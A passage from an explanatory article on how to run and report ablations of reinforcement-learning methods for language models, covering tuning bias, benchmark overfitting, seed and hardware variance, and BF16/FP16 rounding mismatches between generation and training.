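The best learning rate for the policy was 5 to 7.5 times lower without clipping. Smaller steps can apparently provide much of the same benefit as clipping, so the 2017 comparison probably overstated the benefit of clipping itself. The new comparison may slightly favor the unclipped version, because the team also searched over its code-level features while using OpenAI's standard ones for PPO. Even so, PPO was still clearly better on Walker2d.

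PPO was under-tuned in *Back to Basics*, and its large deficit on dialogue probably reflects a poor critic. The 2026 paper *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes a similar problem with baselines that have had no reinforcement learning. It reports that Chandak and colleagues tried to reproduce seven papers' claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning. They found no improvement, because the seven papers had listed much lower scores for the original models than earlier reports had.

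Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score even if the settings make no difference. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 20 runs is on average 2.8 points above the mean, while the best of three is 1.3 points above it. If a team reports the best score for each of two equally good methods, chance alone will make the one with 20 runs appear 1.5 points better on average than the one with three.

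### Reward curves and benchmark scores

Reward curves can rank runs in the wrong order, as they did for the two failed runs in the N+ summarization study. *Back to Basics* tested λ and clipping using reward, but compared whole algorithms using both reward and GPT-4's judgments. Its conclusions about λ and clipping are therefore less reliable as claims about response quality, even apart from its weak PPO baseline.

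An answer checker avoids a reward model's errors, but a score on one benchmark can still be a poor guide to general ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated a model called LIMR, which scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math. On the 2025 problems, LIMR scored 7.8% and the base model 8.7%. They interpret such differences as overfitting to the older benchmark. An ablation that used only AIME 2024 could credit a part of PPO with improving reasoning when the gain does not extend to new problems.

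### Noise between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues also evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. But if the answers to AIME's 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs.

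In the team's final table, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten evaluations. If two equally good models are each evaluated once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Averaging ten evaluations of each model reduces this to about 2.1 points. The team recommends at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks.

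Scores also vary with hardware. The same model's AIME score differed by as much as 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

Evaluating one model repeatedly does not show how much the result would change if the model were trained again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that variation from training was roughly twice as large as the usual evaluation error. Those runs trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, so the ratio may differ in other setups.

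*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how this can change a ranking. It compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, using three training seeds and AIME problems.

| Seed | Correct per attempt, GRPO (%) | Correct per attempt, Cue-GRPO (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts, GRPO (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
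| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

The variant had higher accuracy per attempt than GRPO in the main experiment, but GRPO was slightly ahead with the other two seeds. When both were given 256 attempts, the variant did better with all three seeds.

A single run can also hide a difference. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), VC-PPO's average score on six benchmarks was 0.17 points higher than GRPO's in the first pair of runs, and 0.89 points higher over three runs of each.

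GRPO's three AIME 2024 scores in that study had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With that much variation, the gap between two single runs must be about 3.5 points to exceed two standard errors. Three of DAPO's five parts each added less than that.

### Rounding differences between generation and training

Hugging Face's RLOO trainer and ScaleRL's baseline both had trouble because the programs for generation and training round differently. *FP8-RL* (2026) points out that this mismatch can make supposedly on-policy updates off-policy. A part of PPO that corrects or limits such updates may then look essential when it mainly compensates for the rounding mismatch.

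*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to BF16, the bfloat16 format that the RLOO trainer used. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it covers a smaller range in finer steps, and its next number after 1 is 1.00098.

*Relax* (2026) measured a difference between the two programs' log-probabilities of 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If these differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up over a 1,000-token response to about 0.4 in either direction in BF16 and 0.05 in FP16. The whole-response ratio is then typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in BF16 and 1.05 in FP16.

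Qi and colleagues tested several algorithms on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. As in the BPCO tests, a sound algorithm should therefore reach nearly full accuracy. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before it deteriorated. Correcting each token's gradient for the mismatch delayed the collapse. A correction based on the whole response prevented it, but training was slow and accuracy stopped rising at 95%.

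In FP16, a plain policy gradient with an importance ratio reached 99%, and the algorithms performed almost identically. A researcher who ran the ablation in BF16 would conclude that the whole-response correction is necessary for stability, but in FP16 would find that it adds almost nothing. Training in BF16 but generating responses in 32-bit precision also prevented the collapse, which supports the rounding explanation, although generation took nearly three times as long.

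Changing the number format does not always help this much. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that training collapsed similarly in FP16 and BF16, and that lowering the learning rate on a schedule triggered by response length prevented the collapses. In the *Relax* experiments, FP16 sped up early learning, but the final rewards were about the same. Rounding errors can trigger instability, but how much they change the policy probably also depends on the learning rate and response length.

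The number format can also change the result of a clipping ablation. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO, whose higher upper clipping bound should preserve entropy. Entropy collapsed at first, but it rose after the researchers switched to FP16 and fixed a rounding problem in the log-probabilities.

### What an ablation should report

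Readers can only judge whether a result applies to their own setting if they know the following:

- the starting model, its score before training and the type of reward
- the number of responses per round and per gradient step, and the number of passes over them
- the average response length and the length limit
- λ for the policy and for the critic
- the KL coefficient and the standard deviation of the rewards
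- the software and number format for generation and training, with the measured difference in log-probabilities
- the settings searched for each version, including a new search over learning rates after removing a part
- the result of removing two parts together if they might do the same job
- every training run, including failures, and how long each lasted

Training two methods with the same seeds can make a small experiment much more informative. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained GRPO and a new method, VEPO, with the same three seeds. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard error of the average gain is about 0.1 points when calculated from these paired differences, and about 0.4 when the runs are treated as unrelated. Three pairs are too few to estimate the error precisely, but publishing each pair lets readers see how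 consistent the gain was.

Researchers should also report more than one outcome. In *QLPO* (2026), a method for shortening responses raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.7% to 69.0%, well within the variation between seeds, but cut average response length from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens. Readers would not see this benefit if only accuracy were reported. For chat models, the most useful addition would be blind human ratings of several runs with and without the part being tested.
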